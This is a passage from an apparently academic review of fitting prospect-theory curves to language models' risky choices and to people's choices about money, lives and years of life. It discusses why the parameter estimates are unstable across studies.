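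The choice of criterion also matters for real answers. Cueva reanalysed the certainty equivalents of 179 people and assigned each person to the model that described them best. Under cross-validation, the best model for 78 of them was the full version of prospect theory, with separate curvature for gains and losses. Under description length, it was the best model for only 15, and models with weighting and a straight value function were best for 142. So for most of these people, the evidence for any curvature depends on how strictly the researcher penalises flexibility.

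### Participants who are all the same model

In studies of people, researchers often use hierarchical models, in which they assume that each participant's α, γ and λ come from a common distribution and estimate that distribution at the same time. If two sets of parameters fit one person's choices almost equally well, the model gives more weight to the set that is more typical of the group. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that this makes individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods do.

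A hierarchical fit can separate curvature from probability weighting when each participant's data distinguish them only weakly, but not when the data don't distinguish them at all. If every participant answers only all-or-nothing gambles, pooling their data does not help determine α. The fit will still produce an estimate, but that estimate will depend on the prior or the assumed form of the weighting function.

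With a language model, it is less clear what counts as a participant. Running the same prompt 100 times produces 100 draws from one distribution, and μ already describes how much they vary. Fitting a separate α to each run, as if each were a different person, could make this random variation look like differences in preference. Runs are more like participants if the model sees its earlier choices, as in the study by Wang, Lin and colleagues, because an early answer can influence all the later ones.

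For questions about lives, it makes more sense to treat different wordings or scenarios, such as a flood, a fire and an epidemic, as the participants. The hierarchical fit then estimates a typical α and how much α varies between scenarios, which a user needs to know before relying on the curve in a new case. This requires a good number of scenarios, not just many runs of a few.

Different language models can also serve as participants, but the group is small and its members are not independent. Models from the same company share much of their training, and models from different companies learn from overlapping text. A fit that pulls each estimate towards the group average could therefore hide a real difference in how one model treats lives or probabilities. Researchers who want to compare models should also fit each one separately and report both sets of estimates.

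## What have fits to monetary gambles found in language models?

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) were among the first to fit prospect theory to the choices of language models. In *Decision-making behavior evaluation framework for LLMs under uncertain context*, they reported that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro generally chose much as people do, avoiding risk, showing loss aversion and giving small probabilities too much weight. Companies have since replaced all three, and in studies of newer models, those that reason before they answer mostly choose the option with the higher expected value instead. This makes their curves harder to estimate, because many combinations of α and γ predict those choices.

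### Reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary chooser who always maximises the expected payoff. The study used only three pairs of options.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
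| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical justification. In other prompts, they replaced the stated probabilities with histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The total was 324 prompts per model.

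The best-known models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an expected-value maximiser. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study classes as conversational, the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group closely resembled the human participants, with whom the highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. The participants' choices correlated at only 0.14 with expected value, but the researchers had picked questions on which people tend to depart from it.

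The conversational models were also inconsistent. Their choices depended on the order of the options, and turning gains into losses changed their choices more than it changed people's. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of the models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical one often helped less. The prompts didn't specify whether the model should explain before or after choosing, so a model may have picked a letter first and justified it afterwards.

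The two groups may differ because of their training or because of the reasoning they write before each answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* points to training, because open models trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the first group and their conversational counterparts like the second. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found evidence that written reasoning matters by testing some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, with reasoning switched on and off. Without reasoning, how often a model chose the gamble often hardly changed as the gamble's expected value rose. With reasoning, it rose steeply near the point where the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value. Switching reasoning off doesn't change a model's training, so the written reasoning must have an effect of its own.

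Marks and Vollberg found a similar divide in June 2026. Five of their nine models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) accepted between 94 and 99.9 percent of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option, and at most 10 percent of those with a lower one. GPT-4o-mini accepted 83 percent of the better gambles but also 54 percent of the worse ones. Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled.

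This pattern depends on the prompt stating the probabilities. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B the same prize from an urn with even chances or one with unknown chances, it strongly preferred the even chances, showing an ambiguity aversion they describe as nearly complete. Expected value gives no reason for this preference unless the model treats the unknown chances as worse than even.

### Three questions and too many curves

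The fitted parameters in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* are less precise than they look, because three pairs of all-or-nothing gambles contain little information about curves. The researchers fitted the Tversky-Kahneman weighting function in two versions. One has separate sensitivities for gains and losses, μ_gain and μ_loss, and the other has a single μ and a loss aversion parameter λ. Every question involves only gains or only losses, so the two versions are the same model with μ_loss = λμ. They should therefore return the same α and γ, within the limits of the search. The table shows the estimates from each version, with α before the slash and γ after it.

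| Chooser | Stated probabilities, separate μ | Stated probabilities, one μ and λ | Payoff histories, separate μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 1.33 / 1.16 | 1.01 / 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 1.07 / 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.72 |
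| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.57 / 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 / 2.17 | 0.51 / 1.30 | 1.53 / 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 3.59 | 48 / 0.66 |
| People | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.98 / 0.92 |

Two fits to the human participants' answers give α values of 0.87 and 0.04, with the same mean squared error of 0.004. At α = 0.87, $200 is worth 1.83 times as much as $100, while at α = 0.04 the two amounts are worth almost the same. The researchers attribute the difference to questions about losses, which can't separate λ from μ. But the questions about gains determine μ, so it is more likely that very different curves fit these answers almost equally well, or that at least one search stopped before it found the best fit.

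GPT-5.1 is an example of how this happens with a reasoning model. Its answers follow expected value even in the pair where the options differ by 36 cents. If γ is 1, any α from 0.73 to 1.24 predicts the expected-value choice in all six questions. So do both combinations that the researchers report for GPT-5.1, 0.87 with 0.81 and 1.33 with 1.16. The answers therefore can't be used to choose between the two combinations, and the search returned one or the other.

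The confidence interval for GPT-5.1 reflects the same problem. With separate sensitivities, the estimate of α is 0.87, but its 95 percent interval, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes that estimate. The interval comes from a parametric bootstrap in which most of the refitted curves apparently converged on the other combination. For DeepSeek-R1, both ends of the interval for μ_gain are 832, which suggests that the search never moved μ_gain from its starting value.

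Five versions of the reasoning model Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion parameters and from different stages of training, all have an α of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16. The versions probably all gave the expected-value answers, so the shared estimates reflect the questions and the upper limit of 1,000 on μ more than the models.

The cluster of estimates near α = 0.87 and γ = 0.81 has a similar explanation. At these values, the two options in each pair differ in value by at most 4 percent. If γ stays at 0.81, lowering α to 0.85 reverses the preference in the second pair, and raising it to 0.94 reverses the preference in the third. Almost the same curves, combined with a large μ, can therefore fit quite different choices. GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku and the human participants all have an α between 0.87 and 0.89, although their choices were very different.

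The researchers also tried a fit with μ fixed at 1, which gave an α of 338 for GPT-5.1 and 391 for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models' choices were too consistent for such a low sensitivity, so the fit compensated with a larger α.

The payoff histories provide better evidence about the reasoning models. The researchers drew each history at random, so the frequencies varied and each model faced 48 different questions instead of 6. With these histories, the estimates for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are between 0.98 and 1.01 for α and between 0.99 and 1.00 for γ. However, the version with λ gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an α of 0.84 and a γ of 1.24 for the same histories. For conversational models, replacing probabilities with histories changed the parameters a great deal, and α for GPT-4.1 nearly doubled. The researchers advise using the parameters for broad comparisons, not as precise estimates.

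### How straight are the curves of Qwen3?

Tak and colleagues restrict most of their curve fitting to Qwen3-4B with reasoning, because models without reasoning often violated basic axioms of rational choice. For gains, they report an α of about 1 and a nearly straight Prelec weighting function. In their main task, Qwen3 chose between a sure amount of $10, $20, $50 or $100 and an all-or-nothing gamble with a winning probability between 0.30 and 0.70. The gamble's expected value was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower than the sure amount.

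A chooser with the 1992 human parameters would turn down nearly all of these gambles. At a probability of 0.7, for example, that chooser's certainty equivalent is 70 percent of the expected value, so a 15 percent premium is far too small. Qwen3 switched close to the point of equal expected value, so its choices differ from those of people.

All-or-nothing gambles can't separate α from the height of the weighting function, so Qwen3's answers don't show that both curves are straight. Tak and colleagues find the weights by setting the value of the certainty equivalent equal to the weighted value of the prize, which requires a value for α. If α is 1, Qwen3's answers give straight weights, but if α were 0.5, the same answers would give a 30 percent chance a weight of 0.55.

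The logistic rule could break this tie, as it does when choices become firmer as the stakes grow, but Qwen3's choices were almost deterministic and so provide little information for it. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling, so any variation in the choice frequencies came from changes in wording, option order and amounts.

If we assume that the weights equal the probabilities, the main task can determine α quite well. A model that takes every gamble worth 5 percent more than the sure amount and refuses every gamble worth 5 percent less must have an α between about 0.96 and 1.04. The result is best read as showing that certainty equivalents are close to expected value for probabilities between 0.30 and 0.70. It does not cover the very small probabilities that matter in much of safety policy.

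In an experiment with emotions, Qwen3 almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act as if it were afraid. The fitted α fell below 1, and the fitted weighting function gave little weight even to high probabilities. Either change alone could explain why the model avoided gambles, so both may reflect a single shift towards caution.

To measure loss aversion, the researchers offered gambles with even chances of winning $5 to $14 or losing $5 to $14, and Qwen3's λ was close to 1. Several models without reasoning became more willing to gamble as the possible loss grew, which no λ can describe. Qwen3 also put a lower price on objects when selling them than when buying them. People usually do the opposite, which economists often attribute to loss aversion.

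### Ratings and choices give different values

Researchers can also fit a value function to a model's ratings of how good or bad an outcome would feel. Marks and Vollberg collected both such ratings and choices from the same nine models, for sums between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.01, losing £12 is rated only about 4 percent worse than losing £0.20.

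Two models reached exponents of 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all the sums together, but these exponents do not necessarily mean that the models value money almost linearly. In 25 of 30 runs, GPT-5-nano used the amount as the rating, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Ratings made one after another, with the earlier ones still in the prompt, gave exponents in between, from 0.34 to 0.56. The scale ran from −50 to 50, which may also have compressed the ratings of large sums. Marks and Vollberg have not yet tested a wider scale.

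The table compares the ratings with the choices. The choice parameters come from choices between a certain £0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The last column gives the gain, calculated from those parameters, at which a model would be indifferent between £0 and an even chance of winning that gain or losing £5.

| Model | Exponent of ratings, gains | α from choices, gains | λ from choices | Gain that offsets a £5 loss |
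|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.19 | £5.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.08 | £5.33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1.03 | £5.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.59 | £8.68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.05 | £5.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1.04 | £5.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.88 | £2.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.03 | £5.56 |

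The ratings don't predict the choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of the most strongly curved rating functions but the straightest value function in choices, and across the nine models the rank correlation between the two exponents is slightly negative. Most models also rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas their choices usually weighted losses slightly more than gains (λ a little above 1). When Marks and Vollberg used a model's own ratings to predict its choices, they generally did no better than with a value function for money.

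The α values from choices are less informative than they seem. Seven of the nine models would accept the gamble for a gain between £5.13 and £5.63, although their α ranges from 0.22 to 0.97. If gains and losses have the same exponent, a chooser accepts an even chance of winning G or losing L when

G^α > λ · L^α, or equivalently when G/L > λ^(1/α).

Multiplying α by any number k and raising λ to the power k leaves this condition unchanged, so only λ^(1/α) affects which option the chooser prefers. Estimates of α itself come only from how much more consistent the choices become as the stakes grow, and they depend on the logistic rule.

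Gemini 3 Flash's choices show that such an α need not predict a model's answers to other questions. With an α of 0.34 and undistorted probabilities, a 50 percent chance of £10 would be worth about £1.29. Yet the model took 97 percent of all gambles with a higher expected value than the alternative, including those that involved only gains.

The ratio λ^(1/α) is also better than λ for comparing loss aversion, because it doesn't depend on the currency unit. Someone with the 1992 human parameters would demand a possible gain of £12.57 to accept an even chance of losing £5. By this measure, most of the nine models show very little loss aversion, demanding only slightly more than £5. Even that small premium may not reflect loss aversion, because a slight general preference for certainty would also produce it, and most models preferred the sure option when both options had the same expected value.

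### When a perfect fit is a warning

If the fitted curves predict at least 98 percent of a model's choices, Marks and Vollberg report λ and the difference in curvature between gains and losses in parentheses and do not interpret them. Such choices are almost deterministic, and only choices that sometimes go one way and sometimes the other show how a model trades gains against losses.

The rule mattered in their second experiment, in which models decided whether to buy a stock that could rise or fall by stated percentages. Five of the six datasets failed the test. In four of them, λ was 1.106, and for GPT-5-nano its 95 percent interval was only 1.101 to 1.115. The models in these datasets almost always bought the stock when the possible rise was larger than the possible fall, and declined when the two were equal. A range of λ values slightly above 1 predicts the same choices, so the narrow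 interval does not show that λ was estimated precisely.

In the one dataset that passed, Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.007. In the gambling experiment, the same model's λ was 1.07 when it saw each choice separately, 1.18 when its earlier answers stayed in the prompt, and 1.28 when it saw all the choices at once. The intervals for 1.07 and 1.28 don't overlap. Keeping earlier answers in the prompt also made the model less consistent. It took 74 percent of the better gambles and 26 percent of the worse ones, compared with 94 and 10 percent when it saw each choice separately.

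A similar rule for α and γ would exclude much of what *Mind the (DH) Gap!* reports about reasoning models given stated probabilities. The curves for GPT-5.1 and the Olmo reasoning models predict choices almost perfectly, but these models' answers constrain α and γ the least. A high pseudo-R² or correlation is good evidence that the choices follow expected value or something close to it, but it can't identify the values of α and γ.

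### What a persona does to the parameters

Giving the model a character in the prompt can also change the parameters. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and aligning human economic risk preferences in LLMs*, tested whether models choose as a person with a given profile would. The models did this reasonably well in simple situations but less well in more complex economic decisions. The researchers proposed additional training to improve the match. Corazzini and colleagues compared neutral prompts with prompts that gave the model a gender, and found mild loss aversion and small differences between genders.

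These effects are much smaller than the effect of fear in the study by Tak and colleagues. They also induced fear without mentioning it in the prompt, by adding a pattern associated with fear to the network's activity. Qwen3 then became more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the gamble was better. So the model has no single level of caution that holds across all personas.

### Why the studies disagree

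The next table shows results from five studies in one notation. For *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the λ column gives the ratio μ_loss/μ_gain as a proxy for loss aversion.

| Study | Model | α | γ | λ | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | nearer 1 than in people | about 1 for gains | mostly below human values | prompt gave the expected values |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.21 | μ fixed at 1 |
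| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.50 | μ fixed at 1 |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.56 | interval for α from 0.84 to 3.27 |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | GPT-5.1 | 0.87 or 1.33 | 0.81 or 1.16 | not determined | almost deterministic choices |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | about 1 | Prelec weights, nearly straight | about 1 | curves not separable for gains |
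| Marks and Vollberg | GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | not fitted | 1.08 | even chances only |
| Marks and Vollberg | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | not fitted | 1.19 | even chances only |

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Reasoning models follow expected value more closely than conversational ones, and most of the models that Jia and colleagues or Ross and colleagues tested belong to a generation that didn't reason at length before answering. A finding that GPT-4 Turbo resembled people in 2024 is therefore compatible with a finding that GPT-5.1 does not resemble them.

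Much of the rest comes from the methods. For example, two studies fitted the same weighting function to Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices and found an α of 0.50 and 0.93. With undistorted probabilities, an even chance of $100 is worth $25 at the lower value and about $47 at the higher one. Wang and colleagues, who found the lower value, fixed μ at 1 and told the model not to calculate expected values. The other fit left μ free and used prompts without that instruction. The two studies' estimates of γ and λ are closer, but this may be luck, because the interval for γ in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* runs from 0.81 to 4.61.

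For Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues found a γ of 3.65, and one of the two fits in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* gives 3.59, although the questions were quite different. A γ this large probably reflects a simple habit of choosing whichever gain is more likely. That habit may well be a stable feature of the model, but γ describes it poorly, since the other fit to the same answers gives 0.75.

The form of the weighting function also affects what a fit can estimate. Marks and Vollberg used only even chances and no weighting function, so any pessimism about a 50 percent chance of winning had to show up elsewhere in the fit. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* can estimate α and γ separately only because its weighting function has a single parameter.

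None of the three parameters is stable enough to count as a property of a model. Estimates of α change with the choice rule and with whether the model rates outcomes or chooses between them, γ changes with how the prompt presents probabilities, and λ changes with what else is in the prompt. The closest to a stable result is weak loss aversion in recent models. Qwen3 and most of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg studied show it, although Wang and colleagues found higher values of λ for some models.

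Reasoning models' pattern of choices is more stable than any fitted parameter. When a prompt states the probabilities and assigns no persona, they usually take the option with the higher expected value, and most of the recent models prefer the sure option when the two are equal. A fixed bonus for certainty describes this at least as naturally as a curved value function. The two descriptions differ when the stakes change. A bonus of a few pence matters for a £1 gamble but not for a £10,000 one, whereas a power function reduces both certainty equivalents by the same percentage. The experiments by Marks and Vollberg used sums of at most £12, which is too narrow a range to test this well.

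## What do people's choices about lives look like when the same curves are fitted?

Researchers usually compare a language model's curves with human estimates from gambles over money, especially those from 1992. For choices about lives, this comparison is misleading if people treat lives and money differently. A few experiments have fitted prospect theory to people's choices about lives or years of life. Their results suggest that the money curves describe these choices tolerably well for gains but poorly for losses.

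### Strangers' lives and public money

Kemel and Paraschiv (2015) provide the most direct comparison in *Decisions about Human Lives*, a conference paper whose final version appeared in a journal in 2018. They asked the same people to make hypothetical choices about human lives and about public money. Participants were deciding for others in both cases, so a difference between the two sets of answers can't come from people caring more about their own money than about strangers.

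Each participant came to a laboratory, heard a ten-minute presentation and practised on six questions. The gambles involved only gains, only losses or a mixture of the two. The software found each certainty equivalent by repeatedly halving the interval of possible values until it was five units wide, which took five or six choices. The software then filled in a list of up to 20 choices, which the participant had to read through in full, correct where necessary and confirm. For mixed gambles, the procedure searched for the loss that would just offset a given gain.

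For value, they fitted an exponential function instead of a power function. One way to write it, for a gain or a loss of size x, is

v(x) = (1 − exp(−rx))/r for gains, and v(−x) = −λ(exp(rx) − 1)/r for losses,

with a separate r for each. A positive r means that each further life saved adds less value and that each further death counts for more. As r approaches 0, the function becomes a straight line. This form has an advantage over separate power functions for gains and losses, because λ stays the same whether the researcher counts in persons or in thousands.

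The researchers fitted probability weighting with two parameters for gains and two for losses, so each curve could move up or down without changing its bend. They estimated how all the parameters varied across participants, and let the errors grow with the distance between a gamble's outcomes.

People's answers about lives and money differed when losses were involved. For lives, the weighting function for losses was lower and loss aversion was higher. The lower weighting function means that people give less weight to a chance of deaths than to the same chance of losing public money, so they are more willing to gamble when the alternative is certain deaths.

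An example with invented numbers shows the direction of the effect in Prelec's formula. With a = 0.65, raising b from 1 to 1.2 lowers the weight of an even chance from 0.45 to 0.39. If every death counts equally, an even chance of 100 deaths is then as bad as 39 certain deaths instead of 45.

The higher loss aversion is harder to interpret because it partly offsets the lower weights. In a mixed gamble, a possible loss counts in proportion to λ · w⁻(p), where w⁻ is the weighting function for losses. With the invented numbers, λ would have to be 17 percent higher for lives just to keep the chooser as cautious about mixed gambles as before. Any error in the estimated weights also pushes the estimate of λ in the opposite direction. The fit assumed that the parameters vary independently across people, so it can't show whether participants with low weights also had high loss aversion.

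The two versions of the paper also differ on the weighting function for losses, which is more elevated for lives in the 2015 abstract but less elevated in the 2018 version. The later, peer-reviewed version should take precedence. The reversal could come from a new analysis or from the notation, since a larger b means a lower curve in a form like Prelec's. Either way, the finding needs replication before anyone treats it as a firm benchmark.

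### Fires, air crashes and accidents at sea

Taheri and Wang (2018) also found lower weights for chances of death in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*. They asked people about fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. In the first set of experiments, participants answered binary questions about hypothetical rescue missions and tended to choose the risky options.

Expected utility theory can explain this only if each further death counts for less than the one before. In that case, people should also be less willing to make an effort to save one more life when many people are in danger than when few are. Taheri and Wang found no significant decline in willingness, so expected utility theory could not account for both results.

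They then ran a second set of experiments to estimate a value function and a weighting function together. For most participants, the value function was concave, so each further death counted for more than the last, which favours the safe option. Most participants also gave a bad outcome less weight than its stated probability, whether that probability was small or large, and this favours the gamble.

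A made-up example shows how the two curves can combine to produce risk-seeking. Suppose the exponent for deaths is 1.2, so that 20 deaths are 2.3 times as bad as 10, and an even chance has a weight of 0.40. An even chance of 20 deaths is then as bad as

20 × 0.40^(1/1.2) = 9.3 certain deaths,

so the chooser gambles rather than accept ten.

All-or-nothing gambles alone could not establish this explanation, because an exponent of 0.88 with a weight of 0.51 gives the same 9.3 deaths, and the risk-seeking then comes from the value function. The first experiments provide some independent evidence against that alternative, since an exponent below 1 predicts the declining concern that participants did not show. This evidence is limited because, with an exponent of 0.88, the 100th death counts only about 24 percent less than the tenth, and an experiment could easily miss such a gradual decline.

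Both curves differ from the usual ones for money. The 1992 estimates for money make each further dollar lost count for less, and they overweight small chances of a loss. Applied to deaths, they make a 5 percent chance of 100 deaths as bad as about eight certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is five, and someone who counts every death equally and underweights small chances would treat the risk as equivalent to fewer than five certain deaths. Safety policy is often about small chances of many deaths, and the money curves could predict that people treat such a risk as worse than its expected number of deaths when they actually treat it as less bad.

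The concave value function also seems to contradict research on "psychic numbing", in which people care a great deal about a single victim and less and less about each additional one. In some cases their total concern even falls as the victims become statistics. The contradiction may arise because a person choosing between two rescue plans can compare their numbers, whereas a person reading about a single disaster has to judge one number in isolation.

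### Years of one's own life

Health economists have studied the related question of how people choose between treatments that would lengthen or shorten their own lives. In *Prospect theory in the health domain*, Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013) used the method that Abdellaoui and colleagues had developed for choices about money. They recruited 80 business students in Rotterdam and excluded seven who had misunderstood a task.

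The students imagined they had 30 more years to live in full health. In the questions about gains, they chose between a drug that would add a fixed number of years and one with an even chance of adding more. In the questions about losses, a disease forced them to take one of two drugs, both of which could shorten their lives. The gain and loss questions each included seven gambles, with outcomes of up to 20 years. In the mixed questions, students could keep their 30 years or take a drug that might add or take away years.

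The table shows the median certainty equivalents for the three gambles in which one outcome was no change. It also shows the certainty equivalents that a chooser with the 1992 money curves would have.

| Even chance of no change or a change of | Gain: median answer | Gain: 1992 money curves | Loss: median answer | Loss: 1992 money curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.25 | 1.9 | 2.75 | 2.0 |
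| 10 years | 3.85 | 3.7 | 5.75 | 4.1 |
| 20 years | 8.50 | 7.5 | 13.00 | 8.2 |

The money curves are close for gains, but for losses they predict gambling where most of the answers were cautious or neutral. The median student found an even chance of losing 20 years as bad as losing 13 years for certain, although the expected loss is only ten. The study classified students as risk-seeking if at least five of their seven answers were risk-seeking, and none of the 73 students met that criterion for either gains or losses.

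In the fitted curves, pessimism about the probability explains most of the caution for gains, while the shape of the value function explains it for losses. For gains, the value function was almost straight and an even chance had a weight of 0.46. For losses, the value function was clearly concave and the weight was 0.49, which did not differ significantly from one half. With the median estimates, losing 20 years is about 2.9 times as bad as losing ten, compared with 1.8 times for an exponent of 0.88.

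Attema and colleagues warn that the split between value and probability weight is somewhat arbitrary, because they had to estimate the two together and used only one probability. For example, an exponential value function gives less underweighting of a probability of one half than a power function does.

The median λ was 1.18, well below the mean of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found across studies, most of which did not concern health. The middle half of the students had values from 0.76 to 1.83. A single λ also fit the mixed gambles poorly. The median student would risk 3.05 years for an even chance of gaining 3.85, but only 3.95 years for an even chance of gaining 8.50. The median parameters predict about 2.7 and 5.4 years. The researchers suspect that students had in mind a maximum number of years they were prepared to lose.

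The students might have ignored the 30-year reference point and thought only about how long they would live in total. To test this, the researchers fitted a version of the theory in which every outcome is a gain. This version fitted the choices better than prospect theory for only one of the 73 students. So describing outcomes as gains or losses affected the answers, but it didn't produce the risk-seeking about losses that is common with money.

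### Why a year of life is not like a stranger's life

These estimates are evidence that the money curves do not apply to everything people value. They are a weaker guide to choices about how many strangers to save, because a person's own years come one after another and people often give less weight to distant benefits. The students' extra years would have begun 30 years in the future. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate has an exponential value function for years even if every year is equally good when it arrives.

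Discounting doesn't explain all of the results. A constant discount rate would produce the same r for gains and losses, but the students' estimates correspond to about 1.3 percent a year for gains and 6.2 percent for losses. Attema and colleagues suggest that losing most of one's remaining life may resemble financial ruin, and people also tend to become cautious about money when they are close to ruin. They also point out that uncertainty about a loss would end sooner than uncertainty about a gain, since a student who lost 20 years would die after ten.

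None of these explanations applies in the same way to a rescue. A rescue team can save 600 people on the same day, so there is no reason to discount the 600th. If someone's value function for lives saved still flattens, they count the last people saved for less than the first, which is much harder to justify than impatience about one's own future. A patient also risks only their own years, whereas someone choosing between rescue options puts other people at risk, and different people may die under each option.

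### A stated value or a choice

The way the experimenter asks can change how closely people seem to follow prospect theory, even when the outcomes are the same. In *Your money and your life*, Oliver (2018) tested the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, which Tversky and Kahneman considered the theory's most distinctive prediction. The theory predicts that people will avoid risk when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and seek it when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss.

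In Oliver's first experiment on money, 60 postgraduate students imagined being plaintiffs or defendants in a lawsuit over £20,000. Plaintiffs stated the smallest settlement they would accept instead of going to trial, and defendants stated the largest they would pay. The plaintiff's chance of winning was either 90 or 10 percent. A random number then determined whether the settlement took place, which in theory removes any reason to overstate or understate the amount.

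The 1992 curves predict the following answers.

| Chance that the plaintiff wins | Expected payment | Plaintiff's smallest settlement | Defendant's largest settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £18,000 | £13,600 | £15,000 |
| 10% | £2,000 | £3,000 | £2,700 |

A plaintiff with a 90 percent chance of winning therefore accepts a settlement more than £4,000 below the expected award to avoid the trial, while the defendant in the same case prefers the trial to settling for the expected payment. When the plaintiff's chance is 10 percent, the plaintiff prefers the trial to settling for the expected award, and the defendant will pay more than the expected payment to avoid the trial.

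When Oliver asked people to state values, he found qualified support for the fourfold pattern across his experiments on money, and strong support when the outcomes were years of life gained from treatment. When people instead chose between pairs of options involving years of life, the pattern was much weaker and remained significant only for treatments that added a short time.

The stated values alone would suggest that prospect theory suits health at least as well as money, while the choices alone would suggest that it mostly fails for longer extensions of life. Imai and colleagues found that estimates for money also depend on how the experimenter asks. A difference between lives and money is therefore credible only if the experimenter asked about both in the same way, as Kemel and Paraschiv did. Comparing the students' λ with the average from other studies doesn't meet this condition.

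### At least 200, or exactly 200?

In the disease problem, people may also interpret the options differently. Programme A saves 200 of 600 people, but its description leaves out what happens to the other 400. David Mandel, a psychologist, proposed in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Number words are often used this way. For example, a motion that "needs 200 votes to pass" also passes with 201.

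On this reading, the sure option in the version about survivors is better than it looks, because more than 200 people might survive. In the version about deaths, "400 people will die" means "at least 400 will die", so the sure option is worse than it looks. Someone who only wants to save as many people as possible could therefore choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. This reversal would not be irrational, and explaining it would require neither a reference point nor a curved value function.

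A researcher who takes the numbers as exact would nevertheless find a curve. Suppose a chooser counts every life equally, takes probabilities at face value and assumes that 15 percent of the people whom the sure option doesn't mention will share the fate of those it does. "s people will be saved" then means an expected s + 0.15 × (600 − s) survivors. This equals the 200 expected survivors of a one-third chance of saving everyone when

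s = (200 − 90)/0.85 = 129.

The researcher records a certainty equivalent of 129 people and, with γ = 1, calculates an α of 0.72. The version about deaths gives a certainty equivalent of 365 deaths and an α of 0.81. Both α values look like ordinary estimates from people's choices about money, but they measure how the chooser completed an incomplete sentence.

Mandel tested the idea by asking participants how they had understood the number in the sure option. Those who read it as "at least" that number showed the usual framing effect, while those who read it as exact did not. He also reported that the effect disappeared or became much weaker when the wording ruled out the "at least" reading.

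Critics dispute how much of the framing effect this explains. The behavioural scientists Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with the word "exactly" for their research blog, Data Colada, and still found a clear framing effect. Other critics considered Mandel's own comparison inconclusive. The split between the two groups of participants could also have another explanation, because people sorted themselves into the groups. Someone who had preferred programme A might say "at least 200" afterwards because it makes the choice easier to defend.

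Philosophers have added that the argument depends on a theory of number words. "200" could literally mean "at least 200", or listeners could read it that way only in some contexts. If the reading depends on context, a researcher can't assume that people read numbers the same way in the disease problem and in a long list of sure amounts.

The replication makes it unlikely that ambiguity explains the whole effect, but a fitted curve would be distorted if even a modest share of readers took "200" to mean "at least 200". When the aim is to estimate curves, the prompt can say that exactly 200 people will be saved and the other 400 will die. This wording also removes most of the contrast between gains and losses, so an experiment on framing has to use "exactly" in both the gain and the loss version instead.

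People also differ in how strongly the framing affects them, and a single pair of human curves would hide these differences. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, gave the same participants many versions of the problem, varying the number of people affected, the probabilities, the disease and the time allowed. The framing effect depended on participants' style of thinking and attitude to risk, measured on five scales.

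### How far the money curves carry over

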